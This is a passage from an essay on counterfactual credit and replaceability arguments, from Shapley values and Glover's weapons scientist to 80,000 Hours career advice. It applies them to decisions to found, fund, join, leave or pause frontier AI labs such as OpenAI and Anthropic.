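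Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for dividing effects this way. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. Without either man, the other would still have invented it, but it seems wrong to say that neither contributed. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Another of his examples is closer to the case of the labs. Ten people each copy GPT-2 and make it freely available, and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

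Sempere also points out that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that meets four simple requirements. The shares must add up to the total, equal parties must get equal shares, and a party that never changes anything must get nothing. Finally, each party's share for two steps taken together must equal the sum of its shares for the separate steps, which he interprets as not caring who came first.

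His other argument is about incentives. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can pay for one $2,000 project together, which does 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they share the large project, each can claim all 15 units, because it would have failed if either had pulled out. That looks better to each than 10, even though the two small projects would do 20 units in total. Under the Shapley value, each gets only 7.5 for the large project, so each funds a small one instead.

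Critics of this argument change the case so that Alice has already given her $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back. Bob can now complete it, for 15 units of good, or pay for a small project that does 10. If he compares his 7.5-unit share with 10, he picks the small project and the world is worse off. Supporters of the Shapley value reply that Alice's gift is now fixed, so Bob is the only person with a decision left to make and should count all 15 units. This reply seems right, but it requires people to settle which decisions are still open before they can use the method.

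Parfit had attacked a cruder rule, which divides the total equally among everyone who takes part. Suppose it takes four people to save a hundred miners, and one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. An equal share of the miners is only 25, so someone following the rule would leave, and fifty more people would die. The Shapley value avoids this mistake if it counts what that person could do alone. They add 100 lives when they join last, which happens in a quarter of the orders, and 50 in the rest. The average is 62.5, so joining is better than leaving to save 50.

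*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) uses Parfit's arguments to defend plain counterfactuals against any division of credit. It says that if three people were each necessary to save three lives, each saved three, and it doesn't matter that these figures add up to nine. On the problem of Alice and Bob, it argues that a counterfactual should include how other people would respond. If Bob's refusal would lead Alice to pay for a small project too, refusing does 20 units of good and he should refuse. A reader commented that the essay treats sharing out credit and deciding what to do as the same task.

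That distinction resolves most of the dispute about the labs. A donor deciding in 2021 whether to fund Anthropic could do nothing about OpenAI, so the relevant figure was 0.2 years. Using the Shapley value of 1.5 years would have overstated the acceleration at stake more than sevenfold. A historian who wants to divide responsibility between the companies can't use 0.2 for each, because that would leave most of the acceleration unattributed.

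Even for sharing out blame, the Shapley value depends on how one counts the parties. Sempere shows this with a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state. If the government counts as one party, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though the events are the same.

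The same happens if Microsoft counts separately from OpenAI. Suppose either lab could have existed alone, as in the earlier case, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and chips to have any effect. OpenAI and Microsoft then get about 0.5 years each, and Anthropic's share rises from 1.5 years to 1.9, even though its conduct is the same in both calculations. Someone who wanted to make Anthropic look worse could just list OpenAI's partners separately.

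Some of the orders may also be impossible. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) raises this problem for machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's output and common methods give weight to combinations that could never occur. If Anthropic's founders needed OpenAI, Anthropic could not have joined first. Counting only the real order would give OpenAI 2.8 years and Anthropic 0.2. The usual defence of including the impossible order is that the orders are a bookkeeping device. Anthropic's extra 0.2 years required both companies, so they share the credit for it equally.

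Finally, the method requires estimating what would have happened with every possible combination of companies present. Two labs require four estimates (both, neither, and each alone), and ten companies would require 1,024. Nobody could make most of those estimates with any confidence, so Shapley values for the whole industry would look far more precise than they were.

### Costs from one world, benefits from another

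The commonest error in these arguments is to count the labs' costs against one baseline and their benefits against another. A defender might do it like this:

> The labs made automated research come half a year later, and they gave the world two more years to prepare for it.

Both figures are in the table at the start of the section. The half year comes from comparing the labs with the same companies under different founders, and the two years from comparing them with a world without the labs. No single comparison gives both:

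- Compared with different founders, the labs delayed automated research by half a year and added half a year of preparation.
- Compared with no labs, they added two years of preparation but brought automated research forward by two years.

In conversation, someone making the same error might say, "Somebody else would have built it anyway, and nobody else would have given us this much warning." But if another ambitious company would have taken the labs' place, as the first half implies, that company would have provided most of the warning too.

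A critic can make the mistake in the other direction. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic did 1,000 person-years of safety research on large models by the start of 2028. If Google had been alone, it would have hired many of the same researchers, and they would have done 900 of those person-years there. At an academic pace, nobody would have had large models to study by then, and none of this work would have happened. The critic says:

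> The labs cost us twelve years, and all we got was 100 person-years of safety research.

The twelve years come from the academic world and the 100 person-years from the world with Google alone. A consistent critic has to choose between losing twelve years in exchange for 1,000 person-years of research and losing three years in exchange for 100. The critic may still think either exchange is terrible. In the academic world, for instance, researchers would have had another twelve years before automated research arrived, and might have used them well. That argument relies on a single baseline, so a defender can answer it using the same one.

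The defender assumes that others would have done the damage but not the good, and the critic assumes the reverse. Either assumption could be true, but someone would have to describe the world in which it holds, with dates and reasons for them. The error is hard to notice because each half of the claim is correct by itself, but it becomes obvious once the speaker has to say what each figure is compared with.

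## Replaceability in career choice: the argument and its limits

"Somebody else would have built it anyway" is a version of an excuse much older than AI labs. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover saw that if this excuse works, it can defend almost anything, since somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or a torturer.

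Nearly forty years later, people who wanted to do good with their careers used the same reasoning to argue that some admired jobs do less good than they seem to, and that some harmful jobs do less damage.

### Glover's weapons scientist

Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he couldn't dismiss the scientist's excuse as irrelevant. He also rejected the reply "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If the act is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take", everyone could do it without increasing the amount of weapons research.

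He looked instead for consequences the scientist had overlooked. A scientist who cares about being useful could look for a better project elsewhere, while the other applicants probably care less about that. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. And a scientist who takes the job meaning to work as slowly as possible has to deceive people every day, a habit that is hard to keep out of the rest of life.

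Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, which Glover called a spiral. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. One person's refusal could likewise encourage others to refuse, though Glover admitted that people usually can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

He didn't think such effects would always be enough to make taking the job wrong. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it. Many people would say that one should refuse to take part in evil whatever anyone else does, a view Glover named after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Glover admired people who live by this view but thought it could put too much weight on avoiding personal involvement in evil when others suffer as a result. He therefore accepted the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway in principle, provided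 that the scientist has considered all the consequences and not just who fills the post.

People often confuse this excuse with the claim that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover answered that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The weapons scientist's excuse is different because he can accept that his contribution might be large and still say that someone else would make an equally large one in his place.

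### From the weapons lab to career advice

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, made replaceability one of its key ideas in the early 2010s. The usual example, which also appears on the EA Forum's page about the term, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon directly saves 100 lives, but if they had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so the net effect is smaller.

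An early article, 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, applied this to investment banking. It assumed for the sake of argument that banking does a lot of harm, and imagined someone who becomes a banker to give away half their pay. If that person stays out, another applicant takes the job, does similar harm and gives away very little; by the article's figures, the top fifth of spenders typically donate about 0.4 percent of their spending. Taking the job would therefore greatly increase donations, while most of the harm would have happened anyway.

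The article did say that some harm remains and that a job must do real good to make up for it. It was less careful about Glover's point that a person's choice influences colleagues, suggesting that only a "particularly messianic figure" would have much effect. Glover himself thought that most people's refusals attract little attention compared with those of someone like Bertrand Russell. But by the reasoning of his bandit story, a small influence on many people still counts.

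The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the argument its fullest academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013; in print 2014). He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. The doctor who would otherwise get the job would save nine, so Sophie's net effect is one life a week. If she instead takes a lucrative job and donates two-thirds of her income, nobody is likely to make those donations in her place.

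MacAskill estimated that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. He reached this figure by guessing that the donations would pay for two charity workers, that those workers would be at a charity ten times as effective, and that half of what the graduate would have achieved at the first charity would have happened anyway. Replaceability contributes only a factor of two to the 40, while the choice of a better charity contributes a factor of ten.

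MacAskill also extended the argument to harmful jobs. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she probably causes no more carbon emissions than whoever would have taken the job instead, and she may be able to cause fewer. Nobody is then worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

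MacAskill did not extend this defence to careers such as hit man and concentration camp guard. He also recognised that a financial trader may harm different people than a replacement would, leaving some victims worse off. In such cases he required that the harm be an unintended side effect and that, if the trader causes as much harm as a replacement would have, the donations do much more good.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that even if everyone in the mortgage securitisation business gave away all they had ever made, they could not undo the harm it had done. MacAskill could reply that a whole industry did this harm and that one trader adds little to it. But every trader can say the same, which is the overdetermination problem that Shapley values are meant to solve.

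### What the discount depends on

The size of the discount for replaceability depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance that someone else fills the post, and *q* the replacement's output as a share of what the first person would have achieved. Then

net effect = direct effect × (1 − *p* × *q*) + effect of what the displaced person does instead

Suppose a surgeon would save 100 lives in a job, and there is an 80 percent chance that another surgeon would otherwise take it and save 90. On average, 0.8 × 90 = 72 lives would be saved without the first surgeon. The first surgeon therefore saves 28 additional lives, or 28 percent of the direct effect, before counting what the displaced surgeon does instead.

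Sophie's case uses the same *q* of 0.9 but assumes that the charity is certain to fill the post, which leaves a net effect of only 10 percent. A one-in-five chance that the post stays empty nearly triples that effect. MacAskill noted that replacement can be much more complex than in his example but thought this did not affect the philosophical point.

A replacement's output can differ greatly from the hire's even when the two are nearly equal in skill. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in $1 million where the next-best candidate would have raised $800,000, so *q*, the ratio of the replacement's output to the hire's, is 0.8. But if the money comes from a single donor whom only the better fundraiser could persuade, *q* is zero. *q* can also exceed 1, when the replacement would produce more than the hire. A doctor who is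 worse than the replacement does net harm by taking the job, and Schindler did net good because his replacement would have made more for the Nazis.

The last part of the formula can cancel the discount. Suppose the displaced surgeon moves to a hospital that would otherwise have had no surgeon, and saves 90 lives there. Since there is an 80 percent chance that someone is displaced, this adds 72 lives on average. The total is then 28 + 72 = 100, the same as the direct effect. If the displaced surgeon gives up medicine and does nothing useful, the total stays at 28.

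The formula also leaves out what the first surgeon would have done in another job. Someone choosing between two jobs has to compare their net effects.

### Todd's correction

In July 2015 Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, published a correction titled 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still considered the surgeon argument sound but doubted how much it helped people compare real careers. He had seen people misuse it in two ways:

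- **Ignoring direct harm.** Someone takes a harmful job to earn money or gain skills, and reasons that the harm doesn't count because another person would have done it.
- **Ignoring direct good.** Someone considering work at an excellent charity decides that it would achieve little, because the charity would hire another person instead.

Both groups assume that the net effect is close to zero, but the argument shows only that it is smaller than the direct effect. If the direct effect is large, even half of it would still be a large harm or a worthwhile benefit.

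Todd gave several reasons why the discount might be modest. An employer might not find anyone else suitable at the same salary and might leave the post empty. Organisations often say they struggle to hire, which suggests that their best candidate is much better than the next. And the person who would otherwise have been hired can do useful work elsewhere.

Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts at all. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points to the trading company Jane Street, which he says hires as many qualified people as it can find. If one of them says no, the company just has one fewer employee. In more ordinary job markets, an extra applicant pushes wages down a little. Employers then create some extra jobs, while some other applicants look elsewhere. In the textbook model of supply and demand that Kuhn uses, one extra applicant leads to this many extra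 jobs:

extra jobs = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Demand elasticity measures how strongly employers respond to a change in wages, and supply elasticity measures how strongly workers do. If both respond equally, one more applicant adds half a job. If employers have a fixed number of posts whatever the wage, demand elasticity is zero and the extra applicant adds no jobs.

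In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Todd said the figure is usually between 0.2 and 0.8 extra jobs. If we treat the remainder as the chance that somebody else would have filled the post, *p* is also between 0.2 and 0.8. If the replacement would have been 90 percent as productive, between 28 and 82 percent of the direct effect remains. This range is too wide to support either of the misuses Todd described.

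Paul Christiano replied to Kuhn that even Jane Street's hiring standard probably depends on how many good people enter finance. If more of them apply across the industry, firms can raise their standards and reject some people they would otherwise have hired. He therefore expected the long-run effect to be closer to the ordinary supply-and-demand result than to one whole extra employee, which seems right. He also thought that many, perhaps most, uses of replaceability by effective altruists made their analysis worse.

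Leaving a post empty doesn't always lose all the good its holder would have done, either. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* estimates that British doctors save about 70 lives each over a career on average, but warns that this is a poor guide to what one more doctor would achieve. With one fewer surgeon, the others would presumably treat the most urgent cases first. Counting all of the surgeon's 100 operations could therefore exaggerate the benefit even if nobody else took the job.

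Todd's correction also gave more weight to the moral objections to harmful jobs than the early advice had. Most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences hold that harming someone is wrong even if they would suffer the same harm anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them. Todd added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, and encourage others to do the same. Glover had described much the same side effects in 1975.

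He advised investigating the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. Without that information, he suggested looking at how well the job suits you, whether the organisation does valuable work, and what skills and connections you would gain. He still thought large donations were hard to replace, because so few people give away 30 percent or more of their income, but he now called this a relatively weak reason to choose a job for its salary.

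Todd ended the article with an apology. He wrote that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. In his earlier comment to Kuhn, he had denied that the organisation ever said a person in a harmful career does no net direct harm. In the article, he also regretted waiting so long to correct people who misused the idea. He worried that it had put some of them off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

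Todd thought it "may have been better not to draw attention to" replaceability at all. Glover had considered a similar difficulty. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, people who think harmless-seeming exceptions are fine may use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. Glover thought a moral view could be correct even if it would be better for few people to know about it, which is an awkward position for an organisation that exists to give public advice.

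### The chain of displaced candidates

Three years before the correction, Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement, because the person who loses the job to that worker takes another one, which displaces somebody else, and so on down a chain.

Suppose three hospitals each have room for one surgeon. Without the newcomer, they hire surgeons who save 90, 80 and 70 lives, for a total of 240. A newcomer who can save 100 lives takes the first post, and the others each move down one place:

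| Hospital | Without the newcomer | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 lives | 100 lives |
| B | 80 lives | 90 lives |
| C | 70 lives | 80 lives |
| Total | 240 lives | 270 lives |

Hospital A saves only 10 more lives, but the three hospitals together save 30 more, because the newcomer saves 100 and the surgeon who ends up without a post would have saved 70. If that surgeon finds other useful work, the gain is even larger.

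A later proposal, impact above replacement, uses this difference as a general rule. It borrows from baseball, where analysts estimate how many more games a team wins with a given player than with a substitute who is barely good enough for the league. The proposal compares four ways of counting a worker's impact:

- The naive view counts everything the worker produces.
- The single comparison subtracts what the next person in line would have produced in the same job.
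- The replacement view subtracts what someone barely good enough to enter the field would have produced.
- The "God view" compares everyone's output with and without the worker. It is the correct answer, but nobody has the information to calculate it.

To test them, the proposer simulated a choice between two fields. Each field had a set number of people with different levels of talent, and a set number of jobs that made different use of that talent. The most talented people got the best jobs, and anyone without a job produced nothing. The program then picked a working person at random from each field, treated them as one person with two possible careers, and checked which field each way of counting favoured. It did this 10,000 times for each of four scenarios. The table shows how often each view chose Field A:

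| Scenario | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | God view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fields are identical | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| People in Field A are more talented | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Field A has ten times as many people and jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| Both have 100 jobs, but Field A has 1,000 people and Field B has 200 | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

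The single comparison is very inaccurate when the fields differ in size. The gap between one person and the next tends to be larger in a small field, so each worker looks harder to replace. That gap matters much less once everyone below has moved along the chain. The naive view chooses Field A too often when its people are more talented or face more competition for jobs. The replacement view is never more than four percentage points from the God view.

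These percentages are weaker support than they look. Two views can each imply choosing Field A in half the runs and still disagree in every run, so similar totals don't prove that the views lead to the same choices. The simulation also assumes a fixed number of jobs, employers who always hire the best candidate, and vacancies that pass down the chain immediately. Subtracting the output of the last person hired should work well under those conditions, but real employers make mistakes and leave posts empty for months.

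It is also unclear whom to count as the barely qualified person. For a researcher who studies wild animal welfare, the comparison group could be others in that speciality, all animal welfare researchers, or anyone trying to do as much good as possible. The person who proposed the replacement view gave only a 15 percent chance that people would do noticeably more good by using it.

### When the argument holds

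Someone can treat their net effect from taking a job as close to zero only if three conditions hold. The number of posts must be fixed, so that turning one down doesn't leave the employer with fewer staff. A substitute must be ready to do nearly the same work without a long delay. And the choice must not significantly affect what other people do, for example by leading displaced candidates to do important work elsewhere, changing wages, or prompting colleagues to follow the person's example.

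A city that issues exactly fifty taxi licences and has a long waiting list of good drivers comes close to full replaceability. If one driver turns down a licence, the next person on the list takes it and passengers hardly notice. The drivers on the list can probably find other work of about the same value, so it also matters little which of them gets the licence.

Skilled jobs rarely meet all three conditions, partly because the second makes the third harder to satisfy. A substitute who could do 90 percent of a surgeon's work in one hospital could probably do about as much in another. A better substitute therefore makes the original surgeon less necessary at the first hospital, but also adds more at another hospital if the substitute works there instead. In harmful work, displacing someone can spread the damage, because a weapons scientist who loses a job to a rival candidate may take the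 same skills to another laboratory.

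## Using replaceability to judge founding, funding, joining or leaving a lab

People use "somebody else would have done it" to excuse founding an AI lab, investing in one, joining one, staying at one and refusing to pause its training runs. These decisions differ a lot in how closely they meet the three conditions of a fixed number of places, a ready substitute and no effect on what other people do. For example, an engineer who turns down a job at a lab leaves a vacancy that someone else can fill, but a person who decides not to found a lab leaves none.

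### Founding a lab

In 2015, no second-best team was waiting to start OpenAI if its founders had kept their old jobs. Other people could found labs whether or not OpenAI existed, and several did. A founder therefore usually adds a company to the field. The main exception is when two teams need money from the same backer, since funding one may prevent the other from starting.

A new lab also changes its rivals' plans. Altman's email of May 2015 treated AI as something that would happen anyway, but OpenAI went on to change what Google and Microsoft did about it. Anthropic may have changed OpenAI's plans before it sold anything, while it was still keeping its model private. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

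Two people argued about the size of this effect in a forum exchange on whether a successful, careful AI lab could reduce the risk. The critic distrusted the claim that others would have done the same harm, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened otherwise. One more strong company shows investors that newcomers can compete, and such effects are hard to estimate beforehand. The critic also argued that few labs were close substitutes. In the months after GPT-4 came out, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered models of that quality, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before adding features. The critic guessed that Anthropic had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.

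The defender agreed that releasing a chatbot three months early sped up AI, but thought the effect was small and wouldn't necessarily bring transformative AI forward by three months. In the defender's view, research would have continued in the meantime because the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it arrived. The critic answered that three months was a minimum, because early products attract money and talent that speed up everything after them. The defender replied that the money and talent would have come eventually anyway, so attracting them three months earlier brings transformative AI forward by at most three months.

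The defender seems right about a change that affects only timing. An early launch would bring AI forward by more than the change in its own date only if it made a lasting difference, for instance by drawing in a competitor that would otherwise never have entered. But founding a lab adds a lasting competitor, so the defender's argument is much stronger for launching a product early than for founding a lab.

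The defender also took a more negative view of careful labs in mid-2022 than in 2023. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and one more company could add less to a race already under way. That is a fairly good excuse for someone who founded a lab in 2023, but a weaker one for Anthropic's founders and weaker still for OpenAI's.

### Funding a lab

Investors can be easier to replace than founders. If a start-up wants to raise a fixed sum and has more offers than it needs, an investor who drops out makes room for another. But if the start-up is short of money, each investment adds to what it can spend.

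Let *p* be the share of an investment that others would otherwise have supplied. Those others now have money to spare, and some of it may go to rival AI companies. Call that share *s*. Then

extra money for the lab = investment × (1 − *p*)

extra money for AI as a whole = investment × (1 − *p* + *p* × *s*)

Suppose someone invests $100 million in a lab. Without them, other investors would have supplied $60 million, and half of that now goes to other AI companies instead. The lab gains $40 million and the industry as a whole gains $70 million. "They would have got the money elsewhere" is about the lab's budget, so it only partly answers someone who worries about a race.

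Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. In DeepMind's first years hardly anyone wanted to fund AGI research, so the lab probably could not have raised most of his money elsewhere. By 2021 Anthropic's founders could attract other backers, such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who joined the round that Tallinn led. Without Tallinn, other investors would probably have replaced a larger share of his money than at DeepMind, though perhaps not all of it.

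An investor who fears an AI race should hope that their money replaces another investor's. The lab then grows no faster than it would have anyway, and the stake goes to a shareholder who worries about the race instead of one who is indifferent to it. If the lab could not have raised the money elsewhere, the investor gains the same influence but also causes some acceleration.

Influence was also the stated aim of the best-known grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation said it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than the money. Still, $10 million a year was roughly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017.

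Whether that money was additional depends on what Elon Musk would have given without it. In November 2015 he told his co-founders that he would cover whatever other donors did not. If he had kept that promise, the grant would mainly have saved him $30 million. But he stopped funding OpenAI in September 2017, about six months after the foundation announced the grant, and Microsoft's first $1 billion did not arrive until July 2019. For most of the time between, the grant probably paid for work that OpenAI would otherwise have struggled to fund. The foundation could not have known this in advance, but one donor's promise was weak evidence that the grant would make no difference.

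The grant came up again in 2026, when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Scott Alexander argued on X about the record of effective altruists. Bensinger accused the movement of being a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He is normally a little sceptical that people who worsened the race made much difference, since others might have taken their place. He found this argument less convincing for effective altruists because their views were so unusual. He thought they were politically cautious and tended to play down their fears, and that ordinary scientists in their place would have stated the danger more plainly.

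Alexander denied that they had hidden their fears, pointing to public statements by Karnofsky and Amodei. He also blamed MIRI for introducing DeepMind to its funders and for interesting Altman and Musk in AI. He argued that if MIRI had had its way, Anthropic would not exist and no lab would have safety-minded staff. Instead, xAI, Meta and OpenAI would have raced each other, with alignment teams that did little more than stop models from swearing. Alexander granted that AI would have come a couple of years later, but called those years pointless because people would also have recognized the danger later.

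Both therefore rejected the idea that others would have done the same. Bensinger thinks replacements would have been more honest, and Alexander thinks they would have been more careless. Bensinger's argument depends on his description of the funders being accurate. A safety researcher who knew many of Open Philanthropy's AI staff replied that they had worried about misaligned AI in detail for years, and that the description fitted Anthropic's leaders better. Alexander's imagined race leaves out Google, which owned DeepMind and already had safety researchers there. His claim about the wasted years also holds only if public awareness of the danger grows along with the danger, which might not happen if companies start late with a hardware overhang or if one cautious company leads.

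### Taking a job

Joining a large lab looks most like the cases for which people developed the replaceability argument, because such a lab hires many engineers for similar work. Yet even here, 80,000 Hours, which once popularised the argument, now gives it little weight. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours considers some jobs in safety research, governance and information security among the best available, but thinks the main effect of most jobs at these companies is to speed up AI. Building larger models probably contributes most to this, while adapting finished models for products contributes less directly.

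Its reasons for doubting that an applicant is replaceable are close to those in Todd's 2015 correction, applied to AI companies. Someone who gets an offer will probably do the job better than the next candidate, which increases the harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people.

A job offer is little evidence of how much better the chosen candidate is than the runner-up, and the gap could be tiny when thousands apply. The shortage of talent is better evidence, because it implies that the number of posts isn't really fixed. The shortage also affects where a rejected candidate goes. If an engineer takes a job at Anthropic and the runner-up joins OpenAI, Anthropic is hardly better off than if it had hired the runner-up, but the industry has gained nearly a whole engineer. Someone who cares about the overall speed of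 AI has to count that gain, even though it went to another company.

80,000 Hours says that safety jobs can be very hard to fill, so if a good candidate refuses one, the work may not get done. It also warns that colleagues can gradually talk a new employee out of taking the risks seriously, and that high pay makes it harder to leave. Someone who joins to reduce the risk may therefore lose that motivation but keep a job that a more motivated person could do.

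Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. His farewell essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the world is better off with Anthropic, and whether he should work there. He feels worse about the world when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be. But he doesn't think this settles the second question. He knows safety researchers at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks they are right to be there.

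That seems correct for someone choosing a job, since one applicant can't remove the company. The company's conduct still matters, because a safety researcher's work may help it sell models, and a respected new employee lends it credibility. Carlsmith wrote partly to limit how much credibility he lends the company. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and he thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

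He doesn't rely on being replaceable either. One reason he gives for taking the job is that he is especially well placed to do it, so a substitute would do it less well. He can therefore claim more of the credit than a typical engineer could if his work helps, and he has less of an excuse if it does harm. He says he would admit the mistake and leave in that case.

Carlsmith applies the "someone else will do it" argument to companies. He believes the only workable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He accepts that Anthropic need not shut down on its own today, but thinks there may come a time when it should leave the race and devote itself to advocacy and to alignment research that it gives away. He would also like governments and companies to restrain all developers at once, which would remove the justification.

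### Leaving a lab

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he had moved partly because of its reputation for safety. According to Coxon, whose post on X is quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Zarkesh, who left around the same time, came to see this belief as a constant reason to stay ahead. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

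When a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the company could presumably replace most of his research, but the warning was harder to replace. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two people who still worked there supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Researchers had resigned from AI labs with dire warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with some of what he said.

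This is good evidence that a resignation can change what other people say, but much weaker evidence that it slows anything down. Hubinger and Marks were also influential partly because they were still employees, which counts against advising everyone who shares Coxon's fears to leave. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave roughly that advice in October, when he urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

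Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, uses replaceability to argue against such advice. Some critics think alignment work on current models does harm because it makes them good enough to sell without making superintelligence safe. Halberstadt considers this a reasonable debate for independent researchers but irrelevant to anyone deciding whether to take or keep a job at a lab. Halberstadt argues that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried researcher refuses, someone equally able who doesn't care about extinction will take the job, and the company will move just as fast. Halberstadt advises people to take the job and state publicly, before they start, what would make them quit.

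The replaceability argument is strongest when applied to one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 researchers and can quickly hire 20 substitutes, each 90 percent as productive as the person they replace, but can't find anyone suitable after that.

| Researchers who leave | Work lost, in researchers | Average loss per person leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
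| 50 | 32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 82 | 0.82 |

Each researcher who considers leaving alone can correctly say that the lab would lose only a tenth of one person's work. The 100 separate estimates add up to ten researchers' work, but if all 100 left, the lab would lose 82 researchers' work, because every estimate relies on the same 20 substitutes. This is the same overdetermination problem that arises with companies.

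Uncertainty about what others will do weakens the excuse here, as it did for founders. If there is a 10 percent chance that so many colleagues will leave that no substitutes remain, the expected loss from one more departure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, nearly twice the usual 0.1. A resignation that makes others more likely to follow has an even larger effect. Halberstadt partly recognises this, since he thinks a resignation over a stated limit has more influence on the company and the public, especially if employees coordinate.

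The table treats all researchers alike, so it omits the best objection to a mass departure of worried staff. If 30 of the 100 fear catastrophe and they all leave, the lab hires the 20 substitutes and at first loses only 12 researchers' worth of work, or about an eighth. But it might also lose most or all of the people who would have objected to a dangerous training run. Whether the departure helps therefore depends on how often such objections change a decision. The employees who could most improve safety by leaving together may also be the ones who could most improve it by staying and threatening to leave.

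People who leave a lab can also speed up AI elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and started a competitor, which probably intensified the race more than staying would have. A researcher who moves between frontier labs mostly shifts the harm from one to the other. Bengio's advice is therefore much more likely to slow the industry if the people who follow it move to government, universities or independent safety groups.

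### Pausing a lab

Alexander's *Against SURA* deals with whole companies as well as their staff. He coined "SURA", for Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, to describe a view he thinks has become too popular among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this view, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if the race would continue without them. Their worried employees should quit, whatever their role, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if others will not.

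Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback, Plan C, needs companies that care about alignment to be in front, so he objects to asking them to give up their places. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) states the underlying prediction that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and everybody would take more risks. The post was sponsored by Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work.

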